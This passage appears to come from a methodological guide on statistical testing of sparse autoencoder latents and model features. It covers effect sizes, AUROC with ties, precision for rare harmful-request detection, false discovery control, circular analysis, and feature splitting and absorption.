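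These conversions can fail badly for other distributions. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, simulated pairs of groups with between 10 and 1,000 observations. One group was always standard normal, and the other differed in its mean, spread or skewness. Cohen's d still accurately estimated the standardised difference in means, but the AUROC and overlap derived from it were substantially biased in some conditions, particularly when the data were skewed or the spreads differed.

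In one of their scenarios, both groups are normally distributed with a mean of zero, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other has a standard deviation of 5. Cohen's d is 0 and the AUROC is 0.5, although the distributions overlap by only about 35%. A rule that assigns values between −1.83 and 1.83 to the narrow group, and all other values to the wide group, classifies 82% of cases correctly. A neuron whose activations vary more on one group of prompts could distinguish the groups in the same way, but a search based on d or the AUROC would miss it.

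Calculating the AUROC and the overlap directly from the data is therefore safer. Overlap is harder to estimate. Perugini and colleagues estimated it by fitting smooth curves to the observed values, and their estimate was less reliable when the true distributions coincided. In that case, sampling noise can only lower the estimate, because overlap can't exceed 1. Smoothing also works poorly for sparse latents, because it spreads the spike at zero over nearby values. For these latents, it makes more sense to add the smaller of the two groups' shares of zeros to the overlap of the nonzero values.

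### Where the 0.8 threshold comes from

The convention that a d of 0.8 is large comes from the psychologist Jacob Cohen. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019) describes how he chose it. He set a medium effect at 0.5 because he wanted it to be "visible to the naked eye of a careful observer", and a small effect at 0.2, which he considered noticeably smaller but not trivial. He then set a large effect at 0.8, as far above medium as small is below it.

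Cohen drew on examples such as human height and never systematically reviewed measured effects. He called the values somewhat arbitrary and said they rested on his intuition. He recommended first comparing an effect with earlier results in the same field, and offered the labels as a fallback for researchers who had no such results.

Later evidence supports his caution. Schäfer and Schwarz compared 900 randomly chosen effects from ordinary psychology papers with 93 from studies whose researchers had registered their plans in advance. The median correlation was 0.36 in the first set and 0.16 in the second. They attribute the difference to biases in analysis and publication. Typical effects also differed greatly between branches of psychology. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* (2026) reports benchmarks of 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65 for small, medium and large values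 of d in social psychology.

None of these numbers come from model activations. Researchers could build similar benchmarks from the values of d across all the latents in an SAE, but a latent with a large d compared with the others may still separate the groups poorly. In normally distributed data, a feature with a d of 0.8 misclassifies about a third of prompts. Reaching 90% accuracy requires a d of about 2.6.

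A smaller difference can be enough when individual classifications don't matter. Lakens gives the example of an intervention that reliably reduces suicide rates with a d of only 0.1. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (2025) adds that a small but frequent effect can have a larger total impact than a big, rare one. The minimum difference worth looking for therefore depends on how the features will be used. A researcher who wants to monitor requests needs a difference large enough to keep error rates tolerable, while one who studies how training shifts a model's average activations may care about a small d. Choosing the minimum before seeing the results also keeps the researcher from being tempted to set it just low enough to include a particular latent.

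### Cohen's d on sparse latents

Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on a tenth of the prompts in group A and 0 on all other prompts in both groups. Its mean is 1 in A and 0 in B, and its variances are 9 and 0. With groups of equal size, the pooled standard deviation is $\sqrt{4.5}$, or 2.12, so Cohen's d is 0.47. A minimum d of 0.8 would exclude this latent even though it fires only on prompts from A.

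The AUROC is 0.55 because the latent is zero on 90% of A and all of B, so 90% of the pairs between A and B are ties. Converting d to an AUROC as if the data were normal would give 0.63. Both values are low because the latent doesn't distinguish most prompts in A from those in B. Neither value shows that every prompt with a nonzero activation is in A.

Stronger firing would not help. If a latent fires with constant strength on a share $p$ of group A and never in B, the strength cancels out of d:

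$$d=\sqrt{\frac{2p}{1-p}}.$$

The latent must fire on at least 24% of the prompts in A to reach 0.8. If the standard deviation of its firing strengths equals their mean, it must fire on at least 48%. A filter at 0.8 therefore removes every latent that detects a rare kind of harmful request, however reliable the latent is.

Group sizes also affect d when the groups have different spreads, because the pooled variance gives the larger group more weight. The same latent has a d of about 1.05 with 100 prompts in A and 900 in B, but about 0.35 with 900 in A and 100 in B. Its distribution of activations within each group is the same in both cases, and so is its AUROC.

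One remedy is to average the two variances with equal weight. *Meaningful Associations Redux* defines Cohen's d this way, but warns that unequal variances remain a problem. Equal weighting keeps d at 0.47 for the example latent, whatever the group sizes. When the groups' standard deviations clearly differ, Lakens recommends Glass's delta, which divides the difference in means by the standard deviation of one group, usually the control group. This fails here with B as the control group, because the latent is always zero in B and its standard deviation there is therefore zero.

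Ties also affect the probability of superiority, which Perugini and colleagues define as the number of pairs in which A is higher divided by the number in which either group is higher. This matches the AUROC for continuous data, where ties don't occur. For the sparse latent it gives 1.00 instead of 0.55, because it excludes the 90% of pairs that are tied. A reported probability of superiority for a sparse latent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted.

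The top latent in the GPT-2 audit had a lower AUROC than you would expect from its d. Its d was 2.93, which would imply an AUROC of 0.98 for normal data with equal spreads, but Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi measured 0.839 when predicting failure from that latent alone. It was active on 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes. Those frequencies alone give an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.5 × (42/61 − 3/239), or about 0.84, so the strength of firing adds almost nothing to the AUROC.

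Unequal group sizes explain part of the gap. The reported means, d and t statistic imply standard deviations of about 6.9 on failures and 1.7 on successes. The pooled standard deviation is closer to 1.7 because there were four times as many successes. Weighting the two variances equally would give a d of about 2.0, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92 for normal data. The rest of the gap comes from the 19 failures on which the latent was inactive. It was also inactive on nearly all the successes, so no cutoff can separate those failures from them.

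### Precision, recall and rare targets

Recall and precision are more informative measures for a latent used as an alarm. Recall is the share of prompts in the target group on which the latent fires. Precision is the share of its firings that occur on target prompts. In the GPT-2 audit, the top latent had a recall of 42/61, or 69%, and a precision of 42/45, or 93%. The sparse latent in the invented example has a recall of 10% and a precision of 100%.

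Precision depends on how common the target is. Let $\pi$ be the target's share of all prompts, $r$ the recall, and $f$ the false positive rate, which is the share of other prompts on which the latent fires. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Failures made up 20% of the trials in the GPT-2 audit. If only 2% of trials were failures and the latent fired at the same rates within each group, its precision would fall from 93% to about 53%. The AUROC would stay the same, because it does not depend on how common the groups are.

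Researchers usually compare groups of similar size, but harmful requests may be rare in actual use. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. A normally distributed feature with an AUROC of 0.92 has a recall of 84% and a false positive rate of 16% at its best cutoff for balanced groups. Only about 0.5% of flagged requests would be harmful. Raising the cutoff until the false positive rate is 1 in 10,000 increases this precision to about 30% but reduces the recall to 4%.

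If the sparse latent also fires on 1 in 10,000 harmless requests, its recall is 10% and its precision is about 50%. It is the better detector at that false positive rate, even though its AUROC is only 0.55. AUROC averages performance over all possible cutoffs, and most cutoffs produce too many false alarms to be usable when the target is rare.

It is hard to show that the false positive rate is that low. If a latent never fires on 100 harmless prompts, the researcher can be 95% confident only that its false positive rate is below about 3%. At 3%, just 0.3% of its alarms would be correct. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 harmless prompts with no firings. A precision of 100% in a balanced sample of 200 prompts is therefore weak evidence about performance on ordinary traffic. The test prompts also need to be different from those used to select the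 latent, because picking the best of thousands of latents makes its error rates look lower than they are.

### Emotional and neutral prompts

Two published comparisons show that a difference can be statistically significant even when the groups are weakly separated. In the first, *Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness*, Salvi and Wolfson (2026) compared emotional prompts with neutral ones on two language models. They recorded how much the processor slowed its cores to limit heat or power use, rather than the models' activations. They reduced each recording to five summary measures, such as its trend over time (slope) and its irregularity (spectral entropy and Lempel-Ziv complexity). Each trial gives one number per measure, so the statistical problem is the same as for a model's features.

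Salvi and Wolfson ran 20 prompts of each kind eight times on each model, giving 160 trials per condition. They applied the Mann-Whitney test, with a Bonferroni correction, only to measures that differed in the same direction in at least six of the eight runs. Four measures passed on Llama-3.1 70B, with corrected p-values of about 0.001 or less, and none passed on the smaller Llama-2 7B.

To check separation, they used k-means to divide the trials into two clusters on each measure, without using the labels. They then gave each cluster the label of the majority of its trials. The table shows the four significant measures. Each AUROC is the reported U statistic divided by the 25,600 pairs, in whichever direction gives a value above 0.5.

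| Measure | Rank-biserial correlation (size) | AUROC | Clustering accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.31 | 0.65 | 61% |
| Variance | 0.24 | 0.62 | 60% |
| Spectral entropy | 0.27 | 0.64 | 60% |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 0.23 | 0.62 | 59% |

Comparing the accuracies with a 50% baseline makes them look better than they are. Each cluster takes its majority label, so accuracy cannot fall below 50%, and random labels gave an average of 53%. Even the best measure misclassified about 39% of trials.

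The p-values are probably too small as well, because the test counts eight runs of the same prompt as eight independent observations. The difference may also have little to do with emotion. The two sets of prompts were about the same length, but the emotional ones used a more varied vocabulary, and Salvi and Wolfson acknowledge that such differences in wording could affect the processor.

A second experiment on the larger model gave a bigger effect but a higher p-value. In each of 20 sessions, the model processed all the prompts of one kind without a restart, then rebooted and processed all the prompts of the other kind. This gave 20 recordings per condition. The average rate of slowing had a Cohen's d of 0.81, with a corrected p-value of 0.018 under the Mann-Whitney test and 0.073 under a t-test. Cohen's guidelines class this as a large effect, but the raw averages, 12,257 and 11,696, differ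 by only about 5%. Slope, the best measure in the first experiment, had a d of 0.08.

Effect sizes from the two experiments are not directly comparable, because one describes single trials and the other whole sessions. Averaging removes some of the random variation, which can increase d without changing the difference in means. Averaging over tokens has the same effect. A feature with a d of 0.2 between single tokens would have a d of about 1.4 between the means of 50-token prompts if the tokens were independent. If tokens from the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, d would be about 0.36. A reported d is therefore hard to judge without knowing what counts as one observation.

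### Accepted and rejected tokens

The second comparison has a far smaller p-value and even weaker separation. In *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models*, Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026) studied speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and a large model checks them all at once and accepts or rejects each one. The large models were mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, called experts. Qwen3-235B, for example, uses 8 of 128 experts per token in each mixture-of-experts layer.

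Ranjan and colleagues measured the share of experts each draft token had in common with the token before it, and compared accepted tokens with rejected ones. They included only rejected tokens that followed an accepted token, so that the preceding token was accepted in both groups. For the first draft token on Qwen3-235B, the average share was 44.7% for accepted tokens and 48.8% for rejected ones. The comparison included 8,420 rejected tokens and gave a p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹¹¹.

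Cohen's d was only −0.29. For normal data, that corresponds to an AUROC of 0.58 and an accuracy of 56%. The study reports that the distributions overlap by about 85% for its strongest effects and concludes that the measure is too weak to predict whether the model will reject a particular token. With 30 tokens in each group, the same d would give a p-value of about 0.27.

The true d may be even smaller. The study gives a typical standard deviation of about 0.22, which would make d about 0.18 for the difference of 0.04. The tokens also came from responses to MT-Bench, a set of 80 prompts, so they were not independent and the evidence is weaker than the p-value indicates.

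The difference shrank when Ranjan and colleagues repeated the comparison on other data. For the first draft token on Qwen3-235B, the median difference was about 1.8 percentage points across a benchmark's task categories and 0.2 points across sets of prompts in other languages. The original difference had a p-value of 10⁻¹¹¹, which makes chance an implausible explanation for it, but the difference may not be as large on other prompts.

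However, the average mattered more than the separation for the study's main question, which was whether rejected tokens made checking drafts take more resources than accepted tokens suggested. Checking draft tokens takes fewer resources when they share experts. In most of the models, rejected tokens shared at least as many experts on average as accepted tokens did, so the estimates based on accepted tokens were, if anything, slightly too high.

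## Do a significance filter and an effect-size filter together control false discoveries?

Many researchers keep a feature only if it passes a significance test and meets a minimum effect size, a practice biologists call double filtering. On a volcano plot, with effect size on the horizontal axis and −log₁₀ of the p-value on the vertical, the features that pass are in the top left and top right corners. *Application of Volcano Plots in Analyses of mRNA Differential Expressions with Microarrays* (2011) gives one reason for using both filters. A gene whose measurements happen to vary little can get a tiny p-value for a small difference that may not be real. Adding the effect-size filter can improve the list, change nothing or make the list worse, depending on how ranking the features by effect size compares with ranking them by the significance test.

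### When the two filters are the same

The t statistic from the ordinary t-test is Cohen's d multiplied by a number that depends only on the group sizes. If the researcher measures every feature on the same prompts, a cutoff on d is therefore equivalent to a cutoff on t, and only the stricter of the two has any effect. The table shows the smallest d that passes Bonferroni correction with 16,384 features, and how many normally distributed null features would have a d above 0.8 or below −0.8 by chance.

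| Prompts per group | Smallest d that passes Bonferroni | Null features beyond 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.73 | 256 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | Practically 0 |

With fewer than about 74 prompts per group, the Bonferroni-corrected test is stricter than a minimum d of 0.8. With more prompts, the minimum d is stricter, so the test removes no additional features.

The last column shows why an effect-size filter alone fails in small samples. With 20 prompts per group and no true difference, d varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.32, so a d of 0.8 is only 2.5 standard deviations from zero. A search could therefore return 256 "large" effects when no feature differs.

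The rank-sum test and the AUROC are equivalent in the same way, apart from ties. Ma and colleagues ranked features by Cohen's d and also required a d of at least 0.3, a Bonferroni-corrected rank-sum p-value of at most 0.01 and an AUROC of at least 0.6. With 1,000 texts per group, an AUROC of 0.6 is at least 7.7 standard deviations above 0.5, which would pass a correction for millions of tests. Every feature that met their AUROC threshold therefore also met their significance threshold.

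### When the filters rank features differently

A latent can have a very small rank-sum p-value but also a small Cohen's d. Suppose a latent fires on 60 of 100 harmful prompts and 20 of 100 harmless ones, with the same distribution of strengths in both groups when it fires. Its AUROC is 0.70, and its p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ easily passes Bonferroni correction. But if a few activations are so strong that the standard deviation of the strengths is three times their mean, d is only about 0.2, and a filter requiring d ≥ 0.8 would remove the latent.

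Welch's t-test and d can also lead to different conclusions, because the test does not pool the variances. In the GPT-2 audit, the top latent had a d of 2.93, which would give a t of 20.4 in the ordinary test, but its Welch t was 11.4. A latent with the same imbalance in spread and a d of 0.8 would have a Welch t of about 3.1, below the roughly 5.3 needed to pass Holm. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found 146 latents that passed Holm and 105 with a d beyond 0.8 in either direction, and each filter removed some latents that the other kept.

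### BH does not cover the filtered list

BH's guarantee applies only to the full list of discoveries. If the researcher then keeps only some of them, the proportion that are false can rise, because the filter may remove a larger fraction of the true discoveries than of the false ones.

*Inflated false discovery rate due to volcano plots* (Ebrahimpoor and Goeman, 2021) explains why this happens when the filter uses the raw difference in means. The observed difference is the true difference plus sampling error, and the error is larger for features whose values vary more. Keeping the largest observed differences therefore favours noisy features as well as features that truly differ. Null features usually outnumber the others, so a feature that passes because of its noise is more likely to be null, even if null features are no noisier than the rest.

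In simulations of 20,000 genes in two groups, with 6 to 24 subjects in total, the gene with the largest observed difference among those that passed BH at 5% was a false positive in 77% of runs in the worst setting. This happened most often when null genes were noisier than genes with a real difference, and mostly stopped when null genes were less noisy.

They also drew small samples from real data on children with *Shigella* infections and healthy children, and used the remaining children to decide which genes truly differed. The top gene was a false positive in about 16% of 1,000 draws, while the expected rate was below 5%. In one draw they describe in detail, BH found 546 genes and the filter kept 420, but 17% of those kept were false positives.

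That single draw is weaker evidence against filtering than it looks. A filter that keeps $K$ of $R$ discoveries can multiply the false share by at most $R/K$, and it reaches that maximum when it removes only true discoveries. Here the maximum is 546/420, or 1.3, so at least 13% of the full BH list was already false. By the same limit, a filter that removes few discoveries is nearly harmless. In an example from *On agnostic post hoc approaches to false positive control* (2019), the filter kept 151 of 163 genes, so it could have raised the false share by at most 8%, for instance from 5% to 5.4%.

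Keeping only the smallest p-values in a BH list is generally safe, according to Ebrahimpoor and Goeman. Requiring a minimum Cohen's d has this effect when the p-values come from the ordinary t-test on the same prompts. Requiring a minimum raw difference in activation does not, and it is risky for SAE latents because their scales vary widely.

A minimum AUROC can cause the same problem when some latents have many tied values. With 100 prompts per group, a latent with no ties needs an AUROC of about 0.63 to reach the BH cutoff of 0.0012 from the earlier example, but a latent that is zero on 90% of prompts needs only 0.57. Suppose the list contains 384 latents that truly differ and 20 false discoveries, and that 300 of the true ones are sparse with AUROCs below 0.6. If none of the false discoveries are sparse, a minimum AUROC of 0.6 will keep 84 true latents and all 20 false ones, raising the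 false share from 5% to 19%.

### Filtering without losing the guarantee

The simplest remedy is to control the family-wise error rate with a method such as Holm's, because the guarantee then holds for any subset of the features it selects. The GPT-2 audit used Holm's method, so its effect-size filter could not weaken the error control.

Focused BH is an alternative for researchers who want to control the FDR. The method comes from *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (2018). The researcher fixes the filter in advance and estimates the false share at each p-value cutoff $r$ by counting only the features that pass the filter:

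$$\text{estimated false share}=\frac{m\,r}{\text{number of filtered features with }p\le r}.$$

The researcher then uses the largest cutoff for which this estimate is at most 5%. In the AUROC example, the cutoff would fall from 0.0012 to about 0.00027. If all 84 true latents have p-values below the new cutoff, the list would contain about 88 latents, four of them false. Ebrahimpoor and Goeman caution that the proof of FDR control does not cover filters based on a minimum effect or on the top $k$ effects. The method still did reasonably well in most of their simulations.

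The paper also proposes a method that lets the researcher choose the filter after seeing the results. It gives an upper bound on the share of false discoveries in every possible subset of features, and with 95% confidence all the bounds hold at once, but they can be very loose. For the 420 genes in the *Shigella* example, the upper bound was 76% and the median estimate was 12%, while the actual share was 17%.

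Newer work may reduce this drawback. In a 2026 article for *ERCIM News*, de Heide describes e-closure, which gives the researcher several lists to choose from instead of one. The FDR guarantee holds even if the researcher looks at the data before choosing.

### Testing for a minimum effect

Even a valid double filter doesn't show that a feature's true effect exceeds the minimum effect size. The significance test shows only that the difference is unlikely to be zero, and the effect-size filter uses the observed effect, which includes sampling error.

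McCarthy and Smyth (2009), in *Testing significance relative to a fold-change threshold is a TREAT*, include the minimum effect size in the null hypothesis instead, which becomes that the true effect is at most $\tau$ in either direction. They calculate the p-value as if the true effect were at the edge of this range, where the null hypothesis is hardest to reject.

The same idea works for the AUROC. If $s$ is the Brunner-Munzel standard error and the researcher cares only about AUROCs more than $\delta$ away from 0.5, an approximate p-value is

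$$p=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lvert\text{AUROC}-\tfrac12\rvert-\delta}{s}\right)+\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\lvert\text{AUROC}-\tfrac12\rvert+\delta}{s}\right).$$

A latent with an AUROC of 0.69 on 100 prompts per group and a standard error of 0.037 is 5.1 standard errors above 0.5 but 2.4 above 0.6, so its p-value with $\delta=0.1$ is about 0.008. That would be significant for a single latent chosen in advance, but not after correcting for 16,384 tests. For normal data, passing Bonferroni against the $\delta=0.1$ null hypothesis requires an observed AUROC of about 0.75 with 100 prompts per group, or 0.625 with 5,000. A latent with a true AUROC of 0.53 will almost never pass, however many prompts the researcher adds. The 0.75 and 0.625 cutoffs are approximate because the Brunner-Munzel test is unreliable at very small p-values.

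McCarthy and Smyth compared their test with five other ways of ranking genes, including double filters, and it had the fewest false discoveries overall. Its advantage over ranking by raw fold change was small, and their simulation gave noisier genes larger true differences, which favours methods based on raw differences. Ebrahimpoor and Goeman's results contradict McCarthy and Smyth's belief that adding a fold-change cutoff to an FDR-controlled list must lower its FDR. According to *edgeR v4*, a paper on a gene-expression analysis package, combining significance and fold-change cutoffs can lose control of the FDR. The package offers a version of the minimum-effect test instead.

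McCarthy and Smyth recommend choosing a minimum effect size below which effects are definitely uninteresting. A feature has to exceed the minimum by a clear margin to pass, so setting the minimum at the smallest interesting effect would exclude many interesting features.

*Topconfects*, another gene-expression package, ranks genes by a lower confidence bound on the effect size, so users don't have to fix a single minimum effect. Suppose two latents each have an AUROC of 0.70 on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. One has normally distributed values, and the other fires on 40 harmful prompts and no harmless ones. The lower ends of their 95% intervals are about 0.63 and 0.65, so the sparse latent would rank higher.

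### Why the best features look too good

Selection also inflates the observed effect sizes of real discoveries. Suppose 1,000 independent features all have a true d of 0.5, and the researcher measures them on 50 prompts per group. Sampling error gives each observed d a standard deviation of about 0.2, and the largest of 1,000 normal values is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The top-ranked feature will show a d of about 1.15. On held-out prompts, it will fall back to about 0.5, because the sampling error that put it first will not repeat. The top 100 features will average about 0.86 and also fall back to about 0.5.

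Correcting for multiple testing does not remove this inflation. With 50 prompts per group, a feature needs an observed d of 0.99 to pass Bonferroni, so any feature with a true d of 0.5 that passes will look about twice as strong as it is, or more. Stricter cutoffs make the overestimate worse. More prompts reduce it, and with 5,000 per group the largest observed d among the 1,000 features would be only about 0.57.

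In practice, true effects vary, so part of the best feature's lead is real. If the true values are normally distributed around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, about as large as the sampling error, the best feature will have an observed d of about 1.4 and a true d of about 0.95.

Even when no feature differs between the groups, the best feature can have a high AUROC. Among 16,384 independent null features without ties, the highest AUROC is typically about 0.67 with 100 prompts per group and about 0.85 with 20.

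### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Using the same data to select features and to measure their effects is called circular analysis or double dipping. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, examined 134 brain-imaging papers from five leading journals. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 papers and could not tell whether another 20 contained one. The distortion may have been small or irrelevant to a paper's main claim, so they did not conclude that the main claims were wrong.

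In one demonstration, they used brain scans of people who saw pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the data to select locations in a brain region that responded differently between conditions, then split the data into training and test halves. A classifier appeared to identify both the type of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy, but it did equally well on random numbers. When they selected locations without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, it fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the type of object.

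Another demonstration shows that a valid correction during selection does not always prevent false discoveries in a later test. The simulated brain region was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in D. It was selected by comparing A with D, with a correction for multiple tests. Comparing A with B in the selected region then gave a significant difference at the 0.05 level in 20 of 100 simulations, although no true difference existed. The selection had favoured locations where noise raised the response to A.

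The GPT-2 audit may contain a mild form of the same error. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi trained a classifier on the 100 latents with the largest d and reported a cross-validated AUROC of 0.927. Cross-validation means repeatedly training on most of the data and testing on the rest. They describe the set of latents as fixed, so the ranking probably used all 300 prompts, including those in each test portion. If so, the 0.927 is too high. A classifier trained on all 768 raw activations, with no selection, reached 0.929, so fixing the error would probably strengthen their conclusion that the latents add no predictive power.

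*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares interpretability more broadly with neuroscience. Its title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon in which tests that weren't corrected for multiple comparisons found apparent activity. The paper attributes interpretability's problems to more fundamental causes than a missing correction, and recommends treating claims about models as statistical and causal inferences.

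### Splitting the prompts

Data splitting avoids circularity. The researcher selects features on one set of prompts, fixes the list and the direction of each difference, and calculates effect sizes and p-values on the held-out prompts. Related prompts, such as those from one template, must stay in the same set, as protein families do in Yu and Olson's stricter test. Kriegeskorte and colleagues likewise recommend keeping each recording run whole when dividing brain scans.

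Splitting the data reduces statistical power, but by less than halving the sample might suggest, because the test on the second half needs to correct only for the selected features. Suppose a latent has a true AUROC of 0.70, its values have no ties, and nearly all the other 16,383 latents are null. With 100 prompts per group, a Bonferroni test on all the data will detect the latent about 60% of the time. If the researcher instead picks the top 100 latents using 50 prompts per group and tests them on the other 50, the latent has about a 78% chance of being selected and then a 57% chance of passing the test, so the overall chance of detecting it is about 45%.

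Cross-validation wastes less data, but the researcher must repeat the selection in each round, using only that round's training data. Each round can select different latents, so the result describes how well the whole procedure works and gives no clean estimate for any one latent. Collecting new data is expensive in neuroscience, but researchers who study language models can often write or generate new prompts after the search. They can then use all the original prompts for selection and still have an independent test.

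### Trying several layers, pooling rules and thresholds

Reporting only the best of several searches inflates the best feature's effect size as well as the risk of a false positive. With 100 prompts per group, searching 12 layers instead of one raises the typical AUROC of the best null feature from about 0.67 to about 0.69. Trying five pooling rules as well would raise it to at most about 0.70. These increases are small, but they are enough to carry a null feature past the Bonferroni cutoff for a single layer, which is about 0.69.

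The choice of threshold also affects how many features a researcher reports. In the GPT-2 audit, 105 latents had |d| above 0.8 and 209 had |d| above 0.5, so lowering the cutoff from one conventional value to the other nearly doubles the list. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the rule against double dipping to the choice of statistical test, since a researcher who chooses the test after seeing the data can pick whichever gives the smaller p-value.

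Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices matter in circuit discovery, which looks for the connections inside a model that produce a behaviour. He varied seven analysis choices for GPT-2 small on the same name-completion task as the audit, using only options from published implementations. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and he converted each circuit into a standard statement about where and how the model performs the task. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common in late layers.

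Fixing the most influential choice, the metric used to evaluate circuits, reduced the disagreement only to 59%. Fixing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, barely changed it. The study covers one small model and one task, and tests on single features may be more stable than circuits. But the result shows that a conclusion can be stable across samples of prompts and still depend heavily on the analyst's choices.

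Held-out prompts protect against this kind of selection too. The researcher can try any number of layers, pooling rules and thresholds on the first set, as long as they fix the final choice before the test. According to Kriegeskorte and colleagues, the protection ends if the researcher resumes exploring after seeing the held-out results. If a latent fails on the held-out prompts and the researcher changes the pooling rule in response, those prompts have become part of the search, and the next test needs new ones.

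## Which of several correlated features carries the difference?

Even when a list of features replicates on held-out prompts, many of them can differ between the groups for the same reason. If one latent responds to weapons, and weapons are more common in harmful requests, latents correlated with it will tend to differ too. Testing one feature at a time can't show which features add information beyond the others.

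### Marginal and conditional null hypotheses

The tests described so far concern a marginal null hypothesis, which states that a feature is unrelated to the group label. Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, use a conditional null hypothesis instead. It states that a feature gives no further information about the label once the values of all the other features are known. If $Y$ is the label, $X_j$ the feature and $X_{-j}$ all the other features, the two hypotheses are

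$$\text{marginal: } Y\perp X_j,\qquad \text{conditional: } Y\perp X_j\mid X_{-j},$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of".

Suppose latents A and B have these firing patterns on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

| Pattern | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A and B active | 56 | 16 |
| Only A active | 14 | 4 |
| Only B active | 3 | 8 |
| Neither active | 27 | 72 |

A fires on 70 harmful and 20 harmless prompts, and B on 59 and 24. Testing only whether each latent fires gives p-values of about 10⁻¹² for A and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for B, so both pass Bonferroni correction for 16,384 latents. But B is redundant once we know whether A fires. When A fires, 78% of prompts are harmful whether B also fires (56 of 72) or not (14 of 18). When A doesn't fire, 27% are harmful, again regardless of B.

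B is still a true discovery under the marginal null, because it differs between the groups. If the SAE contained 50 noisy copies of A, all 50 would be true discoveries. Controlling the FDR at 5% therefore doesn't limit how much of the list is redundant.

Testing features separately can also miss features that separate the groups only in combination. Candès and colleagues give an example with two coin flips, which also works for latents. Suppose latents C and D each fire on half the prompts in each group. On every harmful prompt exactly one of them fires, and on every harmless prompt either both fire or neither does. Each latent alone has an AUROC of 0.5, but the two together identify the group perfectly.

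In a less artificial case, two neurons' activations both vary with the prompt's topic and have a correlation of 0.98 within each group. If their Cohen's d values are 0.2 and −0.2, each has a p-value of about 0.16 with 100 prompts per group. Subtracting one neuron's activation from the other's cancels most of the variation due to topic, and the difference has a d of 2, or an AUROC of 0.92.

If A had an exact copy, neither would add anything once the other was known, so both would satisfy the conditional null despite separating the groups well. A conditional test can therefore miss features that carry the difference. It is useful for finding a small set of features without repetition, but marginal tests are better for listing every feature that differs. The result of a conditional test also depends on which other features are in the table, and in an SAE those depend partly on training.

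### Splitting and absorption

A larger SAE often divides a concept among several latents where a smaller one uses a single latent, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied an SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B, and found that one latent responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L".

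To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on the most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split when adding a latent raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. Each of the two L latents covers words that the other misses, so they are not redundant.

Splitting can make a difference harder to detect. A latent that fires on 40 of 100 harmful prompts and no harmless ones easily passes Bonferroni in the running example. If the SAE splits it into four latents that fire on 10 prompts each, none of them reaches the 19 firings needed to pass.

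Absorption is less visible. It occurs when a latent for a specific concept also encodes a more general one, and the general latent fails to fire. In another of the Gemma SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect tokens starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the model could spell the word. A latent for the word "short" fired instead, and its direction included a component for "starts with S".

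This happens because the training objective includes a sparsity penalty. "Short" always starts with S, so an accurate reconstruction could use both latents or one latent that contributes both directions. Using one latent lowers the penalty. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small simulation with four known concepts. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general concept stopped firing whenever the more specific concept was present.

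They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the general latents are completely inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect.

In a search that compares words starting with S with other words, the "short" latent could be a correct discovery under both null hypotheses, even though its label suggests it is irrelevant. The general latent would look weaker than expected because it misses the words that other latents have absorbed. A low AUROC for the best latent is therefore poor evidence that the model represents the concept weakly.

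### SAEs that change with the training seed

The random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights can change which latents it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed. They matched each latent to its closest counterpart in the other SAE and called it shared if the directions the two latents read from, and the directions they write to, each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared on Pythia 160M (about 33,000 latents per SAE) and 30% on Llama 3 8B (131,000 latents per SAE).

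Even across nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these latents had clear, accurate descriptions, so a convincing label does not show that another SAE would contain the same latent. SAEs trained with the penalty on total activation described earlier were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active.

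Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report higher stability in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2, and a latent reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time on average. Most latents reappeared in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The 75% figure isn't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, because the models and SAE sizes differ and the matching rule uses only the directions that latents write to.

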